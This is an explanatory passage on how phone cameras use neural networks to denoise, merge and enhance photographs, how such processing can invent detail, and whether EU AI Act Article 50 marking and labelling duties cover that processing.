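# Computational photography, AI generation and disclosure law: what counts as an AI-generated image

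## How a phone makes a photograph and what the law requires to be disclosed

Computational photography uses software to combine, correct or enhance what an image sensor records. Every phone makes photographs this way, and so do most digital cameras. Much of the software consists of fixed formulas written by engineers, but a growing share consists of neural networks trained on large collections of pictures. Some of these networks add detail that the sensor did not record.

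Governments have begun to require disclosure of images made or altered with AI. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and exempts ordinary editing. To apply it to photographs, companies and authorities have to distinguish a photograph that software has processed from an image that AI has generated or manipulated, but the way cameras work makes this distinction hard to draw.

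### From sensor readings to a saved picture

An image sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. Its raw readings do not yet look like a picture, so the camera turns them into one through a series of automatic steps called the camera pipeline, which runs on hardware called the image signal processor (ISP). The order of the steps differs somewhat between makers, but they do much the same work. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) go through these steps to find out where legitimate processing ends.

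Each cell in a phone's camera sensor usually sits under a filter that lets through only red, green or blue light, so it measures one of the three values that a coloured pixel needs. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. Two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates, but people don't generally regard such photographs as fake. The estimates are sometimes wrong, which is why a finely striped shirt can show coloured ripples that the cloth does not have.

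Manufacturers also cannot avoid making some faulty cells. The camera detects them and replaces their readings with values computed from the cells around them. Many cameras do this before the colour step, which would otherwise spread the bad readings to neighbouring pixels.

The phone then merges several exposures. Astronomers and night-sky photographers have long combined many pictures of the same region to bring out faint objects, and photographers merge shots with different exposure times to keep detail in both the shadows and the bright parts (HDR, for high dynamic range). A phone does something similar with one press of a button. It takes a rapid series of short frames, aligns them and combines them. If the random errors in the frames are independent, averaging *n* frames divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so sixteen frames leave a quarter of the noise of one. However, the saved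 picture no longer corresponds to a single instant, and anything that moved between frames needs special treatment.

Some noise, meaning random variation in brightness and colour, always remains, and it is worst in low light, where each cell catches little light. Older denoising methods average similar areas of the picture, which removes some real detail along with the noise. Neural denoising uses a network trained, typically on pairs of noisy and clean pictures, to produce the clean version from the noisy one. Where the sensor recorded very little, the output depends more on the training pictures and less on the scene, and the network may add invented detail, meaning content that the sensor data did not determine.

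The remaining steps are less contentious. Lenses darken the corners of a picture and bend straight lines, so the software brightens the corners and straightens the lines. It also shifts the colours to allow for the lighting, because a white wall under a lamp reflects yellowish light but still looks white to a person in the room. Tone mapping then fits the scene's range of brightness into the smaller range that a screen can show. Finally, sharpening raises the contrast along edges, which makes the picture look crisper without adding information.

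Engineers can build any of these steps with a neural network. Networks have changed phone pictures most in denoising and merging, and engineers often train one network to do several steps at once, such as colour interpolation and denoising. Networks have also added a step, recognising what is in the frame so that a face, the sky or the moon can each be processed differently. It is hard to tell from outside which steps a given phone performs with a neural network. Meding and Sorge warn that marketing claims about AI are no reliable sign that a tool contains any. This matters legally because Article 50 covers only AI systems, and a hand-written sharpening formula is not one.

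After capture, professionals often work from the raw file, the nearly uncorrected sensor data, and do manually the steps that a phone runs automatically. Some AI editing tools only save this kind of labour by finding and removing spots left by dust on the sensor, taking out power lines, or blurring a background that the photographer once had to outline by hand. Others make edits that were hardly possible before. Meding and Sorge mention an Adobe Photoshop function that adds background beyond the edge of the picture and a Luminar Neo slider that slims a person's torso or adds volume to it.

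Editing differs from the pipeline in two ways that matter for disclosure. Someone chooses to make an edit, whereas most people do not know that the pipeline runs. Editing also leaves an earlier file to compare with the result, while a phone normally discards the frames it used to build the picture. On phones the difference has narrowed, because the same device now captures, corrects and offers edits within seconds, and Meding and Sorge note that users might not even be aware of these functions.

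### Four test pictures

Four pictures cover most of the range, from processing that hardly anyone objects to up to plain fabrication.

- The denoised night shot: someone photographs a dim street without a tripod. The phone merges a series of short frames, and a neural network removes the noise that is left.
- The moon shot: someone points a Samsung phone at the moon, and the camera's Scene Optimizer recognises it and adds lunar texture. A Reddit user published evidence of this on 10 March 2023, and within days Samsung confirmed that it used deep learning to improve moon photographs.
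- The face-swapped group photo: Google's Best Take, a feature of its Pixel phones, takes a series of shots and replaces the face of the friend who blinked with the same friend's face from another frame.
- The generative-fill edit: someone opens a finished photograph in an editor and has a generative model replace part of it, or extend it past its original frame.

The camera recorded every face in the group photo, but the moment it shows, with everybody smiling at once, may never have happened. In the moon shot, the moon was really in the sky, but its surface detail does not come from the exposure.

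### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out four transparency duties. Two concern chatbots and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The other two apply to photographs, and each binds a different party.

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The wording mentions only systems "generating" content, but Meding and Sorge concluded that it also covers the manipulation of an existing photograph. The European Commission reached the same view in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), the July text of its guidelines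 on Article 50, and added that the duty also covers pictures that mix human and AI material. Marking is not required where the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input, and there is also an exception for law enforcement.

A mark can be a watermark in the pixels, data attached to the file, a cryptographic signature, a stored fingerprint or a combination of these. In the Commission's reading, the provider must also make available a means of detecting the mark, and the marking and detection together must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers need not keep a full history of how the image was made. The rule applies to providers wherever they are based, so it covers Samsung, Google and Adobe as well as EU firms.

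Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A deployer who uses AI to make or alter an image that is a deep fake (roughly, a realistic image that falsely appears authentic or truthful) must disclose with a label that the content is artificial. People must be able to perceive the label without tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark instead.

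For some time it was unclear whether ordinary viewers should also see the provider's mark. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information under all four duties in a clear and distinguishable manner. Meding and Sorge inferred that providers would in practice have to add a visible mark, since one that only machines can read would be deceptive. The Commission takes a narrower view and, for marking, applies Article 50(5) to the result a person gets from a detection tool when they choose to check. An AI-altered picture that is not a deep fake may therefore circulate with no visible mark, and only viewers who are already suspicious will learn how it was made.

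The personal-use exclusion narrows the labelling duty further. The Commission's examples of excluded use include a private person who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. The typical phone owner therefore has no duty to label any of the four test pictures, however much the software has changed them. Only the provider's duty to mark can apply. If the same picture appears in a newspaper or an advertisement, there is a deployer, normally the company and not the employee who pressed the button. An advertiser that merely orders a campaign from an agency, with no say in how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. A platform that only hosts the picture is not a deployer either, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

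Recitals 132 to 136, the part of the preamble that explains Article 50, give the reasons for these duties. By the Commission's summary, the duties should make it harder to impersonate, defraud or mislead people, including on a large scale, and should protect trust in what people see. This aim of protecting viewers is a good reason to exempt denoising, because a cleaner picture of a street misleads few people, but a weaker reason to exempt the moon shot. Meding and Sorge report the criticism that a rule built around the audience neglects the victims of deep fakes, above all people shown in pornographic ones without their consent. The EU has since addressed part of that problem in the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026 (full text on EUR-Lex), which prohibits certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Its preamble again distinguishes the mere enhancement of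 an existing picture, such as a change of brightness or background.

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the big phone makers. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, together with the Commission's AI Office, which covers systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

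### Dates, the Code of Practice and the guidelines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems that came onto the market on or after that day had to comply at once. The AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, but it did not delay labelling. Best Take and Photoshop's generative tools are both older than August 2026, so their makers could use the extra time if the marking requirement covers those features at all. During the transition, a publisher had to label deep fakes even if the tools used to make them did not yet mark their output. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advised deployers to ask their suppliers how they marked content and whether they were relying on the transition. Nobody has to go back and mark or label images from before 2 August 2026.

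Two documents explain how to comply, and neither is law. The first is the Code of Practice on marking and labelling, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Code is voluntary and sets out practical steps for providers and deployers. The law firm Faegre Drinker says providers who follow it generally have to mark output in several layers, so that one mark may survive if another is lost. Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have formally assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

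The Code's adequacy gives signatories practical advantages. Authorities will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, and may treat its measures as a mitigating factor when setting fines. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods meet the legal requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and should expect more requests for information. Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus states that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. It also explains the removal of the Commission's power to impose common rules by implementing act. The Commission's July text still described that power as a fallback in case a code proved inadequate.

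The second document is the guidelines, whose content the European Commission approved on 20 July 2026. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until all language versions were ready, and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. When the duties took effect in August, the guidelines explaining them were therefore finished but not yet applicable. The Commission's web page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations. The guidelines were published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 November 2026 under the number C/2026/6005, as the University of Valencia's European documentation centre records in InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026).

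The guidelines do not bind anyone, even after adoption, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. This is a weakness for photographs because neither the Act nor its recitals define "standard editing". The Commission chose the examples that separate a harmless correction from an alteration that needs a mark, and a court could draw the line elsewhere. The Commission describes the guidelines as a first interpretation, which it may amend or withdraw as enforcement cases and judgments come in.

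## Recorded detail and invented detail

Article 50(2) exempts AI that does not substantially alter its input. A camera's input comes from its sensor, so it matters how much of the finished picture the sensor's readings determine. Engineers who restore noisy or blurred pictures have a precise method for working this out, which also shows why sharper pictures are often less accurate.

### What a reading determines

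A short equation describes how a camera records a scene:

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Here *x* is the scene, written as a list of brightness values, and *y* is the list of readings from the sensor. *A* describes what the lens and sensor do to the light. The lens blurs neighbouring points together, and each pixel records one value for the whole patch of scene that falls on it. *n* is noise, the random error in each reading. Restoring a picture means working backwards from *y* to *x*, which engineers call an inverse problem.

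Many scenes can produce the same sensor readings. A pixel that averages two points can give the same value whether the left point is dark and the right one bright, the reverse, or both are grey. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use the term feasible set for all the realistic scenes that could have produced a given set of readings, allowing for noise. These scenes all look alike for a face photographed close up in daylight, but for a distant licence plate at dusk they may include several plate numbers.

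Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, showed how to split a restored picture into two parts. They worked on medical scanners, but the algebra holds for any imaging system that follows the equation above. The measured part is what the readings alone determine reliably. The null part consists of patterns that the system does not register, or registers too weakly to distinguish from noise. Changing the null part alters the picture but leaves the readings almost the same, so whatever a restored picture contains there must come from a prior, a set of assumptions about what scenes usually look like. Engineers can write a prior by hand, for instance by assuming that neighbouring points have similar brightness, or let a neural network learn one from its training pictures.

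In these terms, recorded detail belongs to the measured part. Invented detail is what a learned prior adds to the null part or substitutes for something the sensor measured. Even this split depends on how much noise Bhadra and colleagues choose to tolerate in the measured part.

### One pixel, two possible scenes

Suppose a pixel covers two points of a scene and records their average, 100, on the usual 0–255 scale. Noise is negligible, and in scenes of this type the two points are either (60, 140) or (140, 60), equally often. The measured part is (100, 100). The null part is (−40, +40) in the first case and (+40, −40) in the second, and the reading is the same for both.

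A network trained to minimize squared error returns (100, 100). Each point is then wrong by 40, so the squared error is 1,600 per point, and no other answer has a lower average squared error. But (100, 100) is a flat grey, which never occurs in these scenes.

A generative network, trained to produce realistic pictures, returns one of the two sharp options at random. It is exactly right half the time. Otherwise each point is off by 80, a squared error of 6,400, so the average squared error is 3,200. Both networks' answers average to 100, so both would pass a check against the sensor reading.

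A network could also return an output between grey and full contrast. If it returns (100 + *s*, 100 − *s*) or the reverse at random, its average squared error is 1,600 + *s*². A little contrast adds almost no error, but each further step adds more than the last, and the total reaches 3,200 at *s* = 40.

The equal odds matter too. If nine out of ten such scenes were (60, 140), the answer with the least squared error would be (68, 132), with an error of only 576 per point. This answer has plenty of contrast, although the sensor still recorded a single reading of 100. A network trained only to minimise error therefore also adds detail that the sensor did not record, as long as one option is common enough in its training pictures.

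### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that the conflict in this example is general. It distinguishes two properties of a restoration method. Distortion is the average difference between the restored picture and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored pictures, taken as a whole, match the statistics of natural pictures, whether or not any of them resembles its own original. The closer the match, the harder it is for an ideal judge to tell restored pictures from real ones, and if the match is perfect, the judge can only guess.

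Blau and Michaeli showed that wherever the recording has lost information, there is a limit on how accurate and realistic any method's output can be at the same time. At this limit, reducing distortion makes the output less realistic. This holds for every measure of distortion, including those designed to follow human judgement. The limit is curved, so a method that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and the same is true in reverse.

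They also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest achievable squared error. One way to achieve it is posterior sampling, which means drawing at random from the scenes that fit the readings, in proportion to their probability. This produces exactly twice the minimum squared error, which is why the example gives 1,600 and 3,200. They then compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold. On each of six error measures, no program had both the lowest error and the most natural look.

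For photography, the size of the smallest achievable error matters more than the factor of two. In good light that error is tiny even when doubled. At night or at long zoom it is large, and doubling it can mean visible content that was not in the scene. The theorem is also about averages over many pictures, so it cannot be used to identify the false details in any one of them.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, reached a similar result by measuring uncertainty instead of error. They used entropy power, a measure from information theory that captures how widely the possible errors spread. Perfect realism entails at least twice the uncertainty that inherently remains about a scene once the readings are in, and the conflict between realism and certainty grows as pictures get larger. In their experiments on enlarging images and filling in missing regions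 (the task generative fill performs), more realistic methods had more uncertainty.

Iagaru and colleagues then considered methods that return one picture instead of an average. The picture must look realistic and fit the readings. Every such method will add false detail to some scenes, by up to half the distance between the two most different members of the feasible set. In the example, the method has to pick (60, 140) or (140, 60), and its choice is wrong when the scene was the other one. A better network does not solve this, but the developer can accept the grey answer, return several answers, or record more of the scene.

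Their results also show that a false detail consistent with the sensor readings can shift them by at most twice the noise level, so the sensor could barely detect it. A network whose output fits the readings may therefore turn one blurred digit into another, but it cannot put a pedestrian into an empty, well-lit street. Not every network's output fits the readings. *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on testing restoration methods, distinguishes false detail that contradicts the readings from false detail that fits them. Comparing the image with the sensor data exposes the first kind, but detecting the second requires the true scene or knowledge of the subject.

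### How denoising recovers, smooths and adds

The phone produces the denoised night shot in two stages, which rely on a prior to different degrees. It first merges a burst of frames and then reduces the remaining noise, the usual order according to the survey *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021).

Merging recovers signal by averaging frames that contain the same *Ax* with different noise. This requires no assumption about what streets look like, only that the frames show the same thing. That assumption fails where a cyclist rides through the picture, so the software has fewer usable frames there and more noise remains. Merging can also recover detail that no single frame contains. In the example above, suppose the hand moves slightly between frames, so that the pixel now covers the second point and its right-hand neighbour, whose brightness is 100. The new reading is 120 if the scene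 was (60, 140) and 80 if it was (140, 60), so it distinguishes the two scenes.

The next stage is a network that removes the remaining noise. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) explains that the best network trained to minimise only squared error returns the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one. When there is a lot of noise, these pictures differ in their fine detail, so their average is smooth. For the standard model of random noise, Tweedie's formula gives the output exactly as the noisy picture plus the noise variance times a correction towards more probable pictures. A picture with no noise therefore comes out unchanged. A darker street makes the picture noisier, so the result depends more on the training pictures.

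Customers dislike smooth, waxy night pictures, so developers often train for realism as well. An adversarial loss uses a second network trained to distinguish the denoiser's output from real clean pictures, and penalises the denoiser whenever the second network succeeds. A perceptual loss compares the output with the clean picture by features such as texture instead of pixel by pixel, so plausible texture in slightly the wrong place can score better than blur. *Perception-based Image Denoising via Generative Compression* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose, 2026) uses both kinds of loss to restore the texture that denoisers trained to minimise error smooth away under strong noise.

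Developers can also choose how much realism they want. Blau and Michaeli trained several denoisers on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a different weight on the adversarial loss. As the weight rose, the results went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. The single trained network in *High Perceptual Quality Image Denoising with a Posterior Sampling CGAN* (2021) can produce both kinds of result. It returns one sharp picture at a time, and averaging many of these pictures comes close to the least-error answer. So knowing which network a phone contains is not enough to tell whether its pictures contain invented detail.

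Denoising stops recovering detail and starts inventing it where the output shows one definite structure although the sensor readings fit several. This can happen in one part of a picture and not in another. A shop sign under a street lamp reflects enough light for the merged frames to show its shape, but a brick wall in deep shadow leaves only a faint, noisy patch. A network trained only to minimize error turns that patch into a smooth surface, perhaps with a hint of horizontal lines if most dark walls in its training pictures were brick. A network trained with an adversarial loss may draw crisp bricks, with mortar lines where the sensor recorded nothing.

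The training loss is a useful but unreliable clue to which of these a camera does. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes a camera pipeline with a denoiser trained on pixel-by-pixel error. The clean pictures in the training pairs came from the AI denoiser in Adobe Lightroom, because photographing real ones takes a long time. Any texture Lightroom adds that was not in the scene therefore counts as correct during training. Article 50 also does not mention training losses, and phone owners have no way to look them up.

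### Marking suspect pixels at capture

A manufacturer can find out more than an owner about which detail was invented, because the camera still holds the unenhanced picture. *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* (Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed using that picture to make a mask, a map of the pixels the software may have invented, and storing it with each photograph. All four authors worked at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto when they did the research.

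They described two ways to make the mask. The simpler one treats the AI step as a black box and compares the picture before and after it. Software fits a smooth formula that converts the old colours into the new ones as closely as possible. The formula can brighten or tint a picture but can't draw new objects, so the mask flags pixels where the real output differs strongly from the formula's result. In their demonstration, a network for correcting exposure added clouds to an overexposed sky where the input contained no information, and the mask flagged the clouds.

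The other way requires control over the training. Engineers first train the network on error alone, then continue training with an adversarial loss, and keep both versions. The mask is the difference between their outputs. In a test of fourfold enlargement, a Korean character became a different one, and a 9 and a 6 both looked like 0. The mask highlighted all three. In a variant, a second network adds detail to the output of the error-trained one, so everything the second network adds is suspect.

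The mask adds little to the file size. A typical 12-megapixel photograph takes 2 to 4 MB. A full-resolution mask takes 150 to 300 KB, and a half-resolution mask takes 64 to 96 KB, or about 2 to 3% of the file. If several steps in the pipeline use AI, each passes its flags to the next, and the saved mask combines them.

The weak point is that someone has to decide how large a difference makes a pixel suspect, and the paper gives worked examples but no error rates. The black-box method may also flag ordinary sharpening, since a smooth colour formula cannot reproduce that either. The mask also does not reveal detail invented earlier in the pipeline. Punnappurath and colleagues point out that many phones merge a burst of frames even for the raw file, the format that photographers trust as nearly untouched. If a generative network does the merging, the raw file can contain invented detail too.

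### Recovering the picture before enhancement

A mask locates the suspect pixels but does not restore what was there. Three of the same researchers, with colleagues from the University of Toronto, developed a method that stores a small record with each photograph, from which the owner can rebuild the picture as it was before the AI enhancement (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*).

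In their examples, digital zoom turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N and made an 8 look like a B. On another plate, GQB became 608. Enlarging a face changed the direction of its gaze and the shape of its mouth and teeth. A network that brightened a dark picture made a QR code unreadable, although the duller original still scanned. In other pictures the word "mail" became "mall", a brown eye turned green and the strap of a bag disappeared. They picked the text examples by hand, and they call most invented content in camera pictures benign, mainly sharper edges and texture. But they warn that someone could use a photograph with an altered plate as evidence against the wrong car's owner.

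The record consists of two small neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. At capture, the camera holds both the enhanced picture and the version that went into the AI step. The encoder summarises the area around each pixel of the enhanced picture. It is trained in advance for each type of enhancement and then stays fixed. The decoder uses this summary and the pixel's position to predict how much the enhancement changed the pixel. The camera briefly trains the decoder on that one photograph, with squared error as the only loss, and saves both networks in the file. Later, software runs them on the enhanced picture and subtracts the predicted change. The encoder is 127 KB and the decoder 53 KB. Their total of 180 KB is roughly 5 to 9% of a typical 12-megapixel file and does not grow with the picture's resolution.

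Masud and colleagues tested three kinds of enhancement on public datasets:

- Photographs enlarged fourfold came from DIV2K, with 800 pictures for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The enhancement was Real-ESRGAN, a widely used enlargement network. The output of its version trained on error alone served as the authentic picture, and the output of the version with further adversarial training served as the enhanced one.
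- For enlarged text they generated 2,000 synthetic pictures with the software of MARCONet, a network for sharpening text, and kept 200 of them for testing.
- Low-light pictures came from the LOL dataset of 500, of which 50 were for testing. The dark originals served as the authentic pictures, and a network called AutoDIR brightened them.

They measured success by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score in decibels (dB) that rises as squared error falls. Halving the squared error adds about 3 dB. A PSNR of 33 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 23 dB corresponds to about 18.

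| Method | Enlarged photographs (dB) | Enlarged text (dB) | Low-light pictures (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 KB record | 32.96 | 31.26 | 36.34 |
| Hashgrid, similar size | 29.20 | 30.32 | 35.65 |
| NeRF, similar size | 29.46 | 26.63 | 36.24 |
| SIREN, similar size | 28.75 | 27.56 | 34.87 |
| Large network without any record | 32.25 | 27.22 | 23.04 |

Hashgrid, NeRF and SIREN are earlier designs for storing a picture in a small network. Here each received the position and colour of every pixel and the same training time per photograph. The last row shows why a record is necessary. A 64 MB network given only the enhanced picture does almost as well on ordinary photographs, but it fails on low-light pictures because it can't tell from a brightened picture how dark the original was. The advantage over NeRF is negligible on low-light pictures. The scores on them also overstate the accuracy of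 every method that has a record, since an error of 4 levels is proportionally larger in a very dark picture than in a bright one.

The paper also tests the obvious alternative of saving the difference between the two pictures as a compressed image. On enlarged photographs of about 12 megapixels, the record reached 35.12 dB. A compressed difference of about the same size reached 27.44 dB, and even a 416 KB one reached only 34.67 dB. Adding a mask and training the decoder only on the flagged pixels lowered the result to 30.28 dB.

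Several obstacles remain before phones could use this method. The extra training took about three seconds per photograph on a powerful graphics processor and was not run on a phone. Only the manufacturer can install the method, because the camera discards the unenhanced picture once it has saved the photograph. The paper also leaves open how to protect the record against tampering, which is the purpose of signed provenance records.

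A more basic problem with the word "authentic" is that the authentic picture in the test on enlarged photographs was itself the output of a neural network, one trained on error alone. In the worked example, the record recovers (100, 100), not the true scene. That is still useful, because a driver accused on the basis of an enhanced plate could show that the camera never resolved the number. But a network trained on error alone can also lean towards what its training pictures favour, as the answer (68, 132) did, so its output is a more cautious estimate, not a neutral record. In a real camera, the picture that went into the last AI step may already contain detail invented by an earlier neural denoiser.

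### Degrees of invention

Colour interpolation is a good test of the distinction because every ordinary colour photograph depends on it. *Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior* (2020) treats it as another case of the measurement equation, in which *A* deletes two of the three colour values at each pixel. The deleted values all lie in the null part, so a prior supplies them. If this were enough to make a picture AI-generated, almost every colour photograph from a camera that interpolates with a neural network would count as AI-generated.

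But the prior here is weak and usually right, since it assumes little more than that neighbouring points have similar colours. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports that averaging the neighbours gave a mean error of 3.37 brightness levels on a test picture, and that much of this error came from noise already in the readings. Invention is therefore better measured by how much the scenes in the feasible set differ from each other than by the share of values supplied. The possible values of a missing red value in a patch of blue sky are nearly identical, while the possible readings of a blurred licence plate belong to different cars. Finely striped cloth, with its false coloured ripples, lies in between.

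Iagaru and colleagues can estimate the size of the feasible set for some scanners and satellite images, but they concede that the boundary between a valid restoration and a hallucination depends on the application. A texture that makes no difference in a holiday picture may matter in a medical scan, so experts would have to set the threshold for each use.

An invented detail may also be correct. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025) enlarged pictures of licence plates with a network that had learned how characters and plates look. Plate-reading software recognised 1.7% of the plates in the original low-resolution pictures and 31.1% after enlargement. Combining the results from five enlarged pictures of the same plate raised the rate to 44.7%. What the network had learned helped, partly by making faint recorded information readable. Still, more than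 two-thirds of the single enlarged pictures did not yield the right plate, and sharpness alone did not show which ones did.

A prior is right more often when the scene resembles the training pictures. Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 images of adults to reconstruct brain scans from a third of the usual measurements. On new scans of adults, it made fewer errors in the null part, which the measurements don't capture, than two methods with hand-written or untrained priors. On scans of children with epilepsy, made on different machines, the advantage disappeared and false structures appeared. Phones probably have the same weakness, so a network trained on millions of typical photographs will do well on typical streets and faces but worse on the unusual detail that may be the reason someone took the picture.

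Most researchers use the word hallucination only for false detail. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines it as content that the restoration method introduces or strengthens, and that looks like meaningful structure but is unfaithful to the actual scene. This excludes blur and missing texture. *Hallucination Score* (2025) bases its measure on what a viewer would notice, so sharp detail that does not seem out of place scores low even if it differs from the original. A neatly drawn wrong digit could therefore score low. This measure may suit a company that wants its pictures to look natural, but it suits disclosure badly because viewers most need to know about the errors they cannot see.

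Definitions based on whether detail is false also require the true scene for comparison, which nobody has after an ordinary photograph. If detail instead counts as invented because of where it came from, the manufacturer can apply the test at capture, much as Punnappurath and colleagues proposed. But this test flags added detail even when it is correct.

Of the four test pictures, the night shot and the moon shot fit this account best, since in both a learned prior can add texture that the exposure did not contain. Generative fill is a simpler case because everything it adds is invented. The sensor has no readings beyond the edge of the frame, and inside the frame the new content replaces what the sensor recorded. The face-swapped group photo does not fit. Every face in it is recorded detail, apart from some blending at the seams, so a mask of invented pixels would be nearly empty even if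 the moment it shows never happened.

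## Whether a camera's own processing is covered

Invented detail has legal consequences only if the marking duty applies to cameras. The July text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) applies the duty when an AI system can generate or manipulate synthetic content, the content is an image, audio, video or text, and no exception applies. A photograph counts as an image. The European Commission's May draft (2026) described images as showing "one moment in time", which fits badly with a night shot merged from many frames, but the July text omits those words.

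For a phone with a generative zoom, or a night mode that adds texture, the argument for marking has four premises:

1. The camera software is an AI system.
2. It generates or manipulates images.
3. The pictures are not mere recordings of sensor data.
4. The software substantially alters its input and does more than standard editing.

If all four are true, the phone maker has to mark the pictures. A maker could object to each of them, with varying success.

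### The software as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) discuss each element, and camera software meets most of them easily. It has enough autonomy even though someone presses the shutter, because nobody specifies the resulting picture exactly. Adaptation after release is optional. The system's objective can be a cost function, such as the squared error a denoiser is trained to minimise.

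Whether camera software counts as an AI system depends mostly on the word "infers". The Commission reads this word as referring to how developers built the system, so software that learned its task from data qualifies. A denoiser trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures is an ordinary case of supervised learning, one of the techniques the Commission lists. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify, so a phone that used only fixed formulas would fall outside Article 50, however much it changed the picture.

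A maker's best objection is that the Commission also excludes some software that learns from data. The exclusions include linear regression, predictors that do no better than a simple average, and models that only speed up established calculations. The Commission's examples of this last kind are models that make weather simulations faster or help satellites allocate bandwidth about as well as established methods do. Long-established use is one sign that software is excluded. Noise reduction is decades old, so a maker could argue that its network only does an old job more efficiently. This argument might succeed for a small sharpening filter whose weights engineers fitted by linear regression. It is much less convincing for a night mode that people buy because older formulas could not produce such pictures.

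A camera pipeline mixes fixed formulas with networks, so it is also unclear what counts as one system. If the whole camera app is a single system, one network is enough to make it an AI system. If each step is a separate system, only the steps that use networks are AI systems. This makes little difference in practice, because the networks' work ends up in the same saved picture. More importantly, being an AI system creates no duty by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

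### Generating or manipulating images

The Commission describes generation as producing synthetic material, for example from a prompt, and manipulation as altering content that already exists. A camera maker can object that a camera does neither, because nobody types a prompt and no picture exists to manipulate before the shutter opens. The raw sensor readings are arguably not content either, since they do not look like a picture until software processes them.

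This objection largely defeats itself, because if no picture existed before, then the software produced it. The European Commission defined "content" in 2025 as new material that an AI system generates. The prompt is only an example. A system built for a single task can also qualify, which matters for software that only improves pictures of the moon. On this point, the July text slightly softens the draft, changing "applies" to "may apply". Because the duty extends to mixed human and AI material, a photograph could qualify even if a network generated only the bricks of one dark wall.

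The word "synthetic" gives the maker a better argument, because the Act does not define it. Few people would call a photograph synthetic because a network estimated the missing colour values in a patch of blue sky. Distinguishing recorded from invented detail would help here, since a network that removes noise and returns an average changes brightness values, while one that draws bricks in a dark patch adds material. But the guidelines do not use this distinction to decide which systems Article 50(2) covers, and leave such cases to the exceptions.

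### Recordings and rendered frames

The July text excludes "mere observations and recordings of data" from physical or virtual environments, for instance by robots or other AI-enabled sensors. A phone camera could count as an AI-enabled sensor, and a photograph is a recording in the everyday sense. But the Commission's examples are electricity use from smart meters, voltage measurements and vehicle locations, none of which are pictures.

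The exclusion for recordings also became stricter between May and July. The European Commission draft required data transmissions to be unaltered but did not state that recordings had to be free of AI generation or manipulation. The July version adds that condition for recordings. This makes the exclusion circular for cameras, because a photograph is a mere recording only if the camera's AI processing does not count as generation or manipulation, which is the point in dispute. The exclusion still helps a camera whose AI only chooses the focus point or the exposure time, because that AI affects what the sensor records but does not alter the result.

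Another exclusion, new in July, covers content from "simple data processing" and gives "a rendered frame" as its only example. Rendering usually means computing a picture from a digital description, such as a scene in a video game, but photographers also use the word for turning a raw file into a viewable picture. That second meaning would not help a camera maker much, because this exclusion too applies only to content that is not specifically AI-generated or manipulated.

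Systems that only select or arrange existing content are also not covered. This exclusion applies to only part of Google's Best Take, which, as Meding and Sorge note, both selects the best frame of a series and swaps faces. Choosing a frame is selection, much like a recommender system choosing songs, but putting a face from one frame into another changes the content.

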